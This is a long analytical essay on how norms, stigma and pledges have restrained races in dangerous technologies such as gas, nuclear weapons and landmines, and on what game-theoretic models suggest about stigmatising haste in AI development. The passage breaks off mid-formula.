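# Stigma and norms that restrain competitive racing in dangerous technologies

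## What a norm against racing is, and how to tell whether it restrains anyone

Rivals in a dangerous technology, whether states or companies, sometimes hold back from a step they could take and might profit from. Scholars of international relations attribute part of this restraint to norms, which are shared ideas about how a decent state or firm behaves, backed by others' approval and disapproval. Sceptics reply that fear, cost or the step's uselessness was usually enough to stop rivals without a norm. The disagreement now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where many of the people building the most capable systems say they are in a race, and some critics want racing to become disreputable.

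Gas warfare and the bombing of cities were both condemned before the Second World War, so condemnation alone cannot explain why bombing spread and gas mostly did not. Gas killed nearly 100,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibited its use in warfare. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), no army used gas on the European battlefields of the Second World War, although the belligerents had stocks of it. (Japan did attack Chinese cities and positions with gas, and the Nazis murdered prisoners in camps with hydrogen cyanide.) On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked every government that might join the fighting to promise publicly not to bomb civilians from the air. His telegram, which the U.S. State Department has published, called the practice "inhuman barbarism", but within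 a few years it was routine.

### The terms

A race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or accepts more risk, mainly because it fears that a rival will finish first. The American atomic bomb project began as a race because its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Firms that hurry because customers are waiting are not racing in this sense.

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, a study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right or wrong. Norms can also govern minor matters such as clothing. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by a researcher who surveys AI scientists about risk, points out that people who find Victorian dress handsome still do not wear it in the street, because it is not done and would look strange.

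A taboo, such as the one against cannibalism, is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. In Tannenwald's account, taboos concern things that a society regards as dangerous, and people expect something awful to follow a violation. She cautions that the nuclear "taboo" in her title began as an ordinary, contested norm. American leaders were already calling it a taboo then, but people came to observe it unthinkingly, as they would a real taboo, only later.

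Stigma is a mark of disgrace that makes others avoid or exclude a person or thing. It can attach to an actor. Dean Rusk, a senior State Department official during the Korean War, recalled that if the United States had destroyed China's cities, it would have "worn the mark of Cain for generations". Stigma can also attach to an object, such as a weapon. The Geneva Protocol, as quoted by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, stated that the civilised world had "justly condemned" gas.

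Delegitimisation happens when a practice once seen as normal or honourable comes to need an excuse, and eventually people accept none. In 1947 Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the atomic bombs fell on Japan, could still write that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. By the Gulf War of 1991, people were saying that only a barbarian would use a nuclear weapon.

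### Use, possession and pace

A norm may forbid using a technology, possessing or making it, or racing to develop it. The Geneva Protocol forbade little besides use. It left states free to develop, produce and stockpile gas, and many of those that ratified it reserved the right to retaliate in kind or to use gas against countries outside the agreement. The later Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids possession. OPCW, which administers the treaty, describes its two main parts in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*: members must destroy their existing stocks, and a permanent secretariat verifies that new ones do not appear.

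A norm against using a weapon can evidently hold while states race to build it. After 1945, with a ban on using chemical weapons in place, the United States and the Soviet Union built up large stockpiles of them. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), puts the combined total at possibly more than 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes. Tannenwald notes in her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* that the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, and that they had grown over the same decades in which using them became less acceptable.

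A taboo can even make room for other harms, because drawing attention to one forbidden category may shield whatever falls outside it. Tannenwald calls these "permissive" effects. In Vietnam, the United States used no nuclear weapons but dropped conventional bombs equivalent in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

The best-documented norms in this field concern how a technology is used, but a norm against racing concerns how fast it is developed, which is harder to define. Grace lists three things that "slowing down" AI might mean: less progress overall, for example from reduced funding; a shift of effort from riskier to safer work; or a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. The last has a precedent in the 1970s, when researchers on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from different organisms) organised a moratorium on their own work and then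 agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments.

Racing is harder to detect than a gas attack or a stockpile that inspectors can count. To tell whether a laboratory has slowed down, observers must know how fast it would otherwise have gone, which outsiders rarely know and insiders may not know either. There is also no natural line between fast and too fast. And because racing depends on why the parties hurry, two laboratories working at the same speed might differ in whether they are racing. A workable norm on pace therefore probably has to use a visible act as a proxy, such as releasing a system before a certain test or continuing past an agreed threshold. Grace gives a modest example of such a norm, in which laboratories develop shared norms for when to pause deployment.

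### Whether speed pays

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace disputes, for AI, the usual assumption that hurrying would benefit whoever hurries and that only conscience or pressure restrains them. Many groups are building AI very fast, but that does not establish that building it very fast is anyone's best selfish move. Grace compares the situation to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the incentives are not those of a chess tournament. The title refers to cities straining to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

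The 2022 essay sets out the reasoning with three small games. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. That is the ordinary arms race. In the "suicide race", any building at all destroys everything, at a loss of 10 to each player. In the "safety-or-suicide race" the chance of destruction is one half, and if the players survive, the arms race payoffs apply. One player's expected results are these:

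| Game | Neither builds | I build alone | Only my rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is always the better move in the arms race, whatever the rival does, and never in the suicide race. In the middle game, the best move is to copy the rival. With the same payoffs, the middle game runs from a 45 per cent to a 90 per cent chance of destruction. Grace says that the numbers are invented, and the loss from human extinction is surely more than ten times the cost of the research. Raising that loss to 100 units moves the lower border down to about 8 per cent. The upper border stays at 90 per cent because, in this game, a rival who builds has already created the whole danger. So a player who takes the risk seriously, but thinks destruction is far from certain,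 may well be in the middle game.

A norm against racing has to do something different in each of the three games. If racing always benefits the racer, disapproval must hurt enough to outweigh the prize. In the middle game, the norm only has to persuade each side that the other will wait, which is much easier, though a single convincing rumour of cheating could undo it. If building the technology is self-destructive, good information is enough. Grace compares this last case to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty.

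A second, richer model in the essay lets each player divide effort between safety and capability. Grace picks settings that seem to favour racing. The chance of catastrophe from an unsafe system is only 7 per cent, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who puts all their effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. Safety is still the better choice in the model, because half of each player's safety work carries over to the other, so the cautious player makes the likely winner much less dangerous. The result depends mostly on this carry-over. Without it, the cautious player would simply lose to a reckless one. Grace raises this objection through a friend she argues with in the essay, who doubts that the other side would use the research. The friend also replies that if there is any hope of surviving, and the rival's values are worse, it still matters a great deal who wins.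 The models are enough to support Grace's claim, which is only that the answer is sensitive to assumptions on which people disagree.

Scott Alexander raises a similar doubt with a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Nobody can say who won the race for electricity, cars or computers, and all developed countries now have them. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He argues that AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if systems past some threshold could improve themselves so rapidly that a lead of months became unbeatable. Writing before GPT-5, Alexander thought this unlikely with the methods of the time, and his argument depends on that judgement.

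In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace herself raised a harder problem for the claim that speed is a mistake even for the selfish. For most people it may not matter whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a good deal. The people who set the pace can gain from it personally while the public carries most of the risk. Haste may not be a mistake for them, in which case better information would not stop it.

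People also use the word "race" as an excuse. Grace observes that it serves to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreement, since the other side will supposedly race regardless. Neither justification holds unless the incentives really are those of a race. Delegitimising racing would largely mean that people stopped accepting this excuse.

### The problem of proof

A state or firm may hold back for reasons other than a norm. It may fear retaliation, what the norm forbids may be of little use or too expensive, or an enforceable law may stand in the way. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, makes the sceptic's case about nuclear weapons using only retaliation and lack of usefulness. It argues that Cold War leaders never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike, and that a strike would have brought one in return. Tannenwald concedes that it is hard to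 establish why something did not happen, and that luck played a part. Another possibility, which people easily forget, is that the occasion never arose. If the great powers had lost interest in fighting each other, as the political scientist John Mueller has argued, their non-use of nuclear weapons against each other needs no separate explanation.

The explanations are also hard to separate. A general staff may have no plans or trained units for a nuclear strike, which looks like a practical obstacle, but it may have none because earlier leaders found the idea repugnant. Treating such obstacles as entirely separate from the norm would then understate the norm's effect. Law is linked to disapproval in the same way. The World Court advised in 1996 that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake, so the law alone hardly settles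 the question. Tannenwald sees treaties as adding to the places where a government would have to defend a decision to strike. Realists, who hold that power and interest drive what states do, say the same forces produce the norms.

One way to distinguish the explanations is to look at restraint where nobody could have retaliated in kind. Tannenwald's examples include the United States in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. These cases are evidence against the theory that fear of nuclear retaliation alone explains restraint. They are weaker evidence against the sceptic's view that the weapons offered no advantage, so each case also needs separate evidence that the weapon would have been useful. Tannenwald argues that a small nuclear bomb used on Iraqi troops in the desert would have had military value and killed few civilians.

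Another sign of a norm is that nobody discusses a useful option, although officials don't discuss useless options either. Tannenwald also counts "taboo talk" as evidence, in which officials cite the norm as a disadvantage of the act or say that the act is simply wrong. If both silence and talk support the theory, it may be impossible to disprove, but it can still be tested by the order in which they occur. As a norm strengthens, officials should first complain about it as a nuisance, later express it as a conviction, and finally assume it without saying so. Over the same period, the burden of proof should shift from those who oppose the weapon to those who want it. Complaints are especially good evidence, since an official who resents a constraint has little reason to invent it.

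What violators and others do after a breach is also evidence of a norm's strength. Hiding or denying a breach suggests that the violator expects condemnation, although secrecy can also preserve surprise or keep enemies from responding. Penalties are stronger evidence, especially when imposing them hurts the punisher or the violator is an ally. These two kinds of evidence can conflict, as they did in a debate over chemical weapons since the First World War. O'Brien took the secrecy and small scale of the attacks as proof of the norm's force, and his critics in War on the Rocks asked why, in that case, other countries did so little once they knew. Both may be right, because a norm can lead a government to lie about a breach without leading other governments to punish it.

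Theory and formal models can show how disapproval would change a choice, but not that it did. Historical and archival cases can show what particular leaders weighed, but only for older technologies and only from the papers that survive. Experiments can isolate a norm's effect, but on people who have little at stake. The record of AI companies and governments shows how they behave under real competition, but it covers only a few years and comes largely from their own accounts.

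## Theory: how such norms form, spread and lose force

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out the best-known theory of how international norms arise, which divides the process into emergence, cascade and internalisation. Its definition of a norm is close to Tannenwald's but ties norms to identity, because in this theory a government often accepts a new norm more because it wants to count as a modern or liberal state than out of conviction.

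### The life cycle

A norm begins with people who campaign for it, whom political scientists call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a banker from Geneva, came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined that armies should treat the wounded and those who nursed them as neutrals. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the idea through the first Geneva Convention. Commanders treated captured medical staff as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Every new norm has to compete in this way with older norms and interests. Campaigners sometimes deliberately violate the older norms to displace them, as the suffragettes did when they smashed the windows of government buildings. Finnemore and Sikkink think it very difficult to explain why people accept the consequences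 of such acts without mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in the cause.

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and its habits affect what they can promote. For example, economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty norms because they could not quantify many of the benefits. Entrepreneurs must then win over governments, and usually get the norm written into international rules that settle what counts as a breach and how others will respond. Scholars long thought that campaigners had little chance of doing this in matters of war and peace. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) reviews campaigns on subjects from landmines to nuclear weapons and tentatively concludes that they need money, well-chosen partners, an issue they can reframe and a good deal of uncertainty about policy. A new technology creates that uncertainty,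 but not necessarily the other conditions.

In the cascade, governments adopt the norm faster, and many do so without pressure from their own citizens. Early adopters press the rest to follow, using praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. Governments give in partly to show that they belong, and partly because their citizens judge them by what other countries say about them. Leaders also want to be respected and to think well of themselves.

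Once people have internalised a norm, they follow it from habit and hardly discuss it. Few people today debate whether slavery is useful or whether women should vote. Much of this internalisation comes from professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers or economists what to value as well as what to do. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes was internalised late, and perhaps not fully. Many norms never get that far. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaign for women's suffrage, but it never won over enough governments to start a cascade.

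### A third of the world's states

The cascade starts at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their main evidence is women's suffrage. Twenty states, then about a third of the total, had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries acted without any. The landmine ban followed a similar pattern. About 60 governments favoured it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

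The evidence for the one-third figure is weaker than it looks. Any norm that becomes nearly universal must pass a third on the way, so the evidence has to come from changes in how fast and why states adopt the norm around that point. Both examples are also norms that succeeded, and the number of states was growing after 1930. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the figure as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Small groups in laboratories can tip at lower shares.

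A norm that took eighty years to emerge would also be far too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Finnemore and Sikkink suspect that norms now spread faster, and point out that the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years.

The success of a norm against racing probably depends much more on which states adopt it than on how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France, which made landmines, were critical to banning them, but a country that neither made nor used them was not. When only a few contestants can build a technology, one that rejects the norm could keep the others racing. Condemnation from a hundred other governments may not slow any of them, unless those governments control something the contestants need, such as components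 or markets.

### How a respectable practice becomes shameful

The life cycle describes who spreads a norm and when, but it does not explain well why some campaigns persuade people and others fail. Grafting, which means tying a new norm to one that people already accept, is part of the explanation. Richard Price, a political scientist who has studied both chemical weapons and landmines, argues that the ban on gas drew strength from a much older prohibition on poison. Campaigners have to build such links. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support while the name invited comparison with male circumcision, which many societies value. They gained support after they renamed the practice "female genital mutilation" and campaigned against it as violence against women.

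Scholars disagree about whether any issue can be framed this way. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink hold that norms spread most easily across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. Price doubts that the horror of a weapon explains much, since gas was no more terrible than other weapons that nobody banned. If Keck and Sikkink are right, a norm against racing is at a disadvantage, because hurrying injures nobody directly and any disaster would follow a long chain of decisions. Price's view gives campaigners more options. They could, for instance, present reckless haste as endangering bystanders, which people already condemn.

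Campaigners can also try to reverse the burden of proof. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Price describes how opponents of landmines made governments defend keeping them, and American officials ended up explaining publicly why they needed mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the officials would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm. In a technology race, the equivalent would be to ask a laboratory that hurries, rather than its critics, to prove its case.

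Shaming targets the violator's standing. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma to states. In this account, others label a state, attach a stereotype to the label, separate "us" from "them", and finally lower the state's status and treat it worse. Much public criticism only labels a state. The Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by perceived corruption, labels countries and affects how much aid they get, but Adler-Nissen counts a case as full stigmatisation only if it involves loss of status and discrimination.

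Targets of stigma can accept it, reject it or treat it as a source of pride. West Germany accepted its stigma after 1945 and slowly regained its standing by confronting the Nazi past. Austria rejected the stigma it faced in 2000, when the far-right Freedom Party joined its government and the other fourteen members of the European Union froze bilateral relations. A summit in Portugal went without its usual group photograph because some leaders did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor. The Austrians insisted that they shared Europe's values and had not violated them. Smaller member states grew uneasy about interfering in a democratic vote, and a committee of "three wise men" reported that the sanctions had strengthened the party. The fourteen lifted the sanctions after seven months, with the party still in office. Cuba's government took pride in American disapproval. Adler-Nissen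 calls this response counter-stigmatisation, and when it succeeds, it makes the accuser look like the offender.

In Adler-Nissen's account, a state's response to stigma depends largely on whether it shares the values behind the accusation and on how powerful it is. A country recovering from civil war may have to accept other people's standards to get help, while a very powerful one may feel it can ignore them. This is a problem for efforts to stigmatise racing, because the leaders of a technology race are usually powerful.

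The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that duelling, footbinding and slavery ended when people came to see them as dishonourable, long after the moral arguments against them were known. Small feet had once marked a respectable Chinese family, but in 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that footbinding made China ridiculous to foreigners. Racing can also bring honour, because people admire whoever comes first. If researchers are partly driven by fame, as Grace suggests, warnings about the danger may do little while the winner can still expect admiration.

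### Pledges that free people from a convention

Some harmful customs survive even though most people who follow them would be better off if everyone stopped. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argues that footbinding was one of them. For centuries Chinese parents crippled their daughters because they believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. A family that stopped alone would have ruined its daughter's marriage prospects. Competition made the custom worse, because families gained when their daughters had smaller feet than their neighbours' daughters.

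Law and argument at first failed to end footbinding in China. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and issued another edict in 1847. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it ensured that the daughters would have husbands. Other societies adopted the method, and one founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. A new government's ban in 1912 succeeded in many places, but by then leading opinion had turned against the custom.

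Economic change might explain some of footbinding's collapse. Mackie discusses a theory that new jobs, schools and transport ended the practice by drawing women away from the patriarchal family. In the forum essay *How moral progress happens*, rosehadshar (2022) uses footbinding to ask how far economic changes, rather than political or cultural ones, have driven moral progress. The speed of the collapse seems to favour Mackie's own theory, since jobs and schools spread gradually, though these were also years of rebellion and revolution. Further support came from Senegal, where villages devised the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting without having heard of his theory. Mackie writes that the pledge succeeded in the village of Malicounda and that neighbouring villages then made their own.

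Pledges end this sort of convention because nobody wants to continue once the others have stopped. Among Grace's games, this is true of the "safety-or-suicide race" but not of the ordinary arms race, where each side has a reason to break an unenforced pledge. Whether the convention account applies to a real race therefore depends on how dangerous the contestants believe the technology is.

### How norms lose force

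Theorists wrote about how norms arise long before they paid much attention to how norms decline. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest only that people are most likely to discard ideas associated with the losing side of a war or blamed for an economic failure.

In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over whether a norm is valid from disputes over how it applies to a particular case. Disputes over validity tend to weaken a norm, but disputes over application can strengthen it, because both sides accept the norm and their argument may clarify it. Austria's quarrel with its neighbours was about application. According to Adler-Nissen, one result was that the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 spelled out when and how the European Union may punish a member for breaching its values. Similarly, a laboratory that answers its critics by denying that it is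 racing concedes that racing would be wrong, while one that calls racing a patriotic duty rejects the norm.

Quiet exceptions can weaken a norm that nobody openly attacks. In 2002, U.S. Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The government could then approve brutal interrogations while still condemning torture in public. The advice leaked in 2004, which embarrassed the government because it had never rejected the norm. The department then withdrew the advice and the norm survived, though it had not protected the prisoners.

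Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn put more weight on what follows a breach. In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), they argue that when violators go unpunished, others copy them, and the norm may decay whether or not another replaces it. This is roughly a cascade in reverse. The rule against bombing civilians seems to have decayed this way in the Second World War, as each side used the other's raids to justify its own. That isn't the only explanation, though, because air forces also believed that bombing cities would help them win.

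In matters of security, the most dangerous rival to a norm of restraint is a government's duty to ensure its country's survival. This duty is why the World Court did not rule out nuclear weapons altogether. A government that appeals to survival can break a norm without shame, because it claims to be meeting a higher obligation. People who defend racing usually argue this way, with many saying that losing would be worse than haste and few saying that haste is good in itself.

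### Conditions for a norm to bind

There is no agreed list of what makes a norm bind, but six conditions recur in this literature or follow from its arguments.

1. The norm draws a clear line. Finnemore and Sikkink report that several scholars expect clear and specific norms to work better than complex or ambiguous ones.
2. Outsiders can see breaches. The Red Cross still collects and publicises violations of the laws of war, since nobody can shame a government for an act that nobody has noticed.
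3. The forbidden thing is of little use, or there is a substitute. Disapproval then has less to outweigh, though it also becomes harder to show that disapproval made the difference.
4. Leading powers back the norm. The first Geneva Convention could not have spread through Europe without Britain and France. Support need not be unanimous, as the landmine ban spread without the United States.
5. Each party expects its rivals to comply. In Mackie's account, this expectation holds a convention in place, and a pledge works by changing it.
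6. Some audience is able and willing to punish. Europe's governments had the means to isolate Austria, but they could not agree for long that they should.

These theories are mostly about states. Finnemore and Sikkink mention companies only briefly, in a note on activists who lobbied McDonald's directly over its sandwich containers. A clear line and low usefulness should matter to firms much as they do to governments. Firms differ from governments most in their audience. Employees can resign, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell, and regulators can fine a company or close it, which nobody can do to a great power. But these groups want different things, and investors who expect the first firm to take most of the market may reward the haste that employees object to.

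Breaches may be harder to detect in a firm than in a state because firms routinely keep their work secret, although their employees move between rivals and sometimes talk. Firms have particular difficulty counting on rivals to comply, because competition law may treat an agreement between companies to slow down as collusion. A norm on firms also needs the support of the market leaders or their governments, much as a norm on states needs the support of leading powers. A government can turn the norm into law, but it can also urge its companies to go faster.

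### The realist objection

Realists doubt that norms have much effect independent of power. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that international institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On this view, powerful states adopt the norms that suit them and press other states to follow. For example, a taboo on nuclear weapons benefits the country with the strongest conventional forces, because a weaker enemy might otherwise use nuclear weapons to offset that advantage. The leader in a technology race has a similar reason to favour a norm against hurrying, and trailing competitors have good reason to be suspicious of it.

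Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, reply that some norms have spread without a powerful sponsor. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. No government had an obvious interest in promoting the norm abroad. Landmines are a harder test of the constructivist view because armies wanted them. *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept drawing American officials into argument about the harm that mines do, exploiting gaps between what the officials said and what they did. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would comply with almost all of a ban that the military had long opposed.

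Finnemore and Sikkink also reject the choice between norms and interests. Campaigners calculate as carefully as anyone else, but they are trying to change what other people want, so saying that a state followed its interests does not explain where those interests came from. This is a fair answer to the claim that norms merely follow power, but it does not show that a norm can restrain a strong state when the stakes are high. Votes for women put no country at a military disadvantage, and the 2014 American policy on landmines made an exception for Korea, where officials thought mines were most useful.

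## Formal models: what disapproval changes in a race

Whether disapproval can restrain a strong competitor depends partly on how large the disapproval is compared with the prize. Researchers can assign numbers to both using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but they invent most of these numbers.

### Putting a price on haste

Suppose that two developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both are fast, neither gains a lead, both run more risk, and each gets 1. A developer that is fast alone gets 5, and its careful rival gets 0. Stigma is a cost, k, which critics can impose in two ways. They may blame every developer that hurries, or only one that hurries while its rival is being careful. One developer's results are these:

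| My choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast, no stigma | 5 | 1 |
| Fast, critics blame all haste | 5 − k | 1 − k |
| Fast, critics blame only haste against a careful rival | 5 − k | 1 |

Without stigma, each developer does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with racing as the dominant choice.

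If critics blame all haste, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does, once the penalty k exceeds 2. When k is between 1 and 2, a developer still does better by racing against a careful rival, but not against a fast one, so the stable result is that one races and the other is careful. The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only one faces a k above 2, perhaps because nobody in the rival's country objects to racing, it will be careful and get 0 while the rival races and gets 5.

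Critics who blame a developer for racing only when its rival is careful are accepting the familiar excuse that the other side is racing anyway. With k above 2, each developer then does best by copying the other, as in Grace's "safety-or-suicide race". This gives two stable outcomes, one in which both are careful and one in which both race. The penalty is the same in both, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

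The same holds in a larger population where developers meet at random. If a share p of them are careful, care earns 3p on average and haste earns 1 + (4 − k)p. Care earns more once p exceeds 1/(k − 1), which is one half when k is 3 and one third when k is 4. (The match with Finnemore and Sikkink's one third is a coincidence, since there is no reason to think that k is 4.) If 40 per cent are careful, a penalty of 3 leaves haste ahead by 1.4 to 1.2, while a penalty of 4 puts care ahead by 1.2 to 1. With only two developers, p is the probability each assigns to the other being careful. Under a harsher penalty, each needs less trust in the other to choose care, and none if critics stop accepting the excuse altogether.

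### Enmity and information

The danger of haste is fixed in the game above, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how much danger to accept. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

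A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
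|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. The danger is lower when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

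Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A norm needs outsiders to see breaches, but the harmful information in the model is about capability, not precautions. Outsiders could in principle learn how careful a laboratory is without learning how far it has got, though an inspector would probably learn both.

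Only relative values matter in the model, so enmity is how bad it would be to lose to a rival, relative to a disaster. It falls if the teams trust each other more or dread disaster more. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest sharing discoveries or merging projects to reduce it. Disapproval could lower enmity if condemning recklessness in general makes disaster more vivid, but a campaign that portrays one country's laboratories as villains may raise it by making losing to them seem worse.

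### When punishing speed does harm

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in this model hurts every firm equally. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk. Two developers advance in rounds towards a large prize. Careful developers pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1, while careless ones avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, s, but may lose everything they have gained. Han's group calls the method evolutionary because developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

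The results depend on how near the prize is. If it is near enough to dwarf ordinary earnings, two thresholds for the risk of a setback matter. Below 1 − 1/s, careless developers as a group do better than careful ones, because they collect prizes s times as fast. But carelessness spreads by imitation at any risk below 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer also takes the whole prize from any careful rival. When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers are careful without being told. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they race even though all of them would gain from care. This is the only range in which a norm or a regulator has a problem to fix.

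Retaliating in kind, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, does not help in a short race, because the careless developer wins the prize anyway. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds developers who punish to its model. A punisher slows a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the media or refusing to collaborate, but also loses some speed itself. Strong punishment reduced carelessness even when the punisher lost as much speed as the target, which is not usually true in other social dilemmas.

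Below the 33 per cent threshold, punishment that was effective and put little burden on the punisher did harm by suppressing risks worth taking. Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with careful rivals, did not do this, but they were usually weaker where care was needed. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better when it is clearly high.

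The finding that punishment can do harm depends on whose welfare counts. The model averages the racers' payoffs. Spreading a setback among the racers does not change the thresholds, but the model leaves out harm to bystanders. A one-in-three chance that a firm loses its investment may be acceptable in exchange for faster progress, but the same chance of a public disaster would not be. For a technology that could kill outsiders, the range in which disapproval does harm would be much smaller.

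If developers promise to be careful, those who break the promise can be punished without anyone first measuring the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) models two developers who can agree to be careful and are punished only for breaking the agreement. A developer that refuses to sign can be careless without penalty, but a typical signatory then stops being careful too. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to sign and take risks do well. When it is moderate, signatories that punish cheats become dominant, and when it is high, developers are careful without any agreement. If punishment is ineffective, some developers sign and cheat. The scheme resembles the anti-footbinding societies in Mackie's account, whose pledges applied only to their members.

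### When restraint is in a state's own interest

Grace doubts that racing always serves the racer's own interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further and argue that it does not. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They dispute that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

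Their point about opponents undermines the argument from dominance, which takes the rival's choice as fixed. In the game above, suppose the rival is careful 90 per cent of the time if I am careful, but only 40 per cent of the time if I race. Being careful then earns 2.7 on average and racing earns 2.6, even without stigma. But my choice has to influence the rival this strongly to matter, and a rival that has already decided to race cannot be influenced.

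Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C. A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause as well if

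C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

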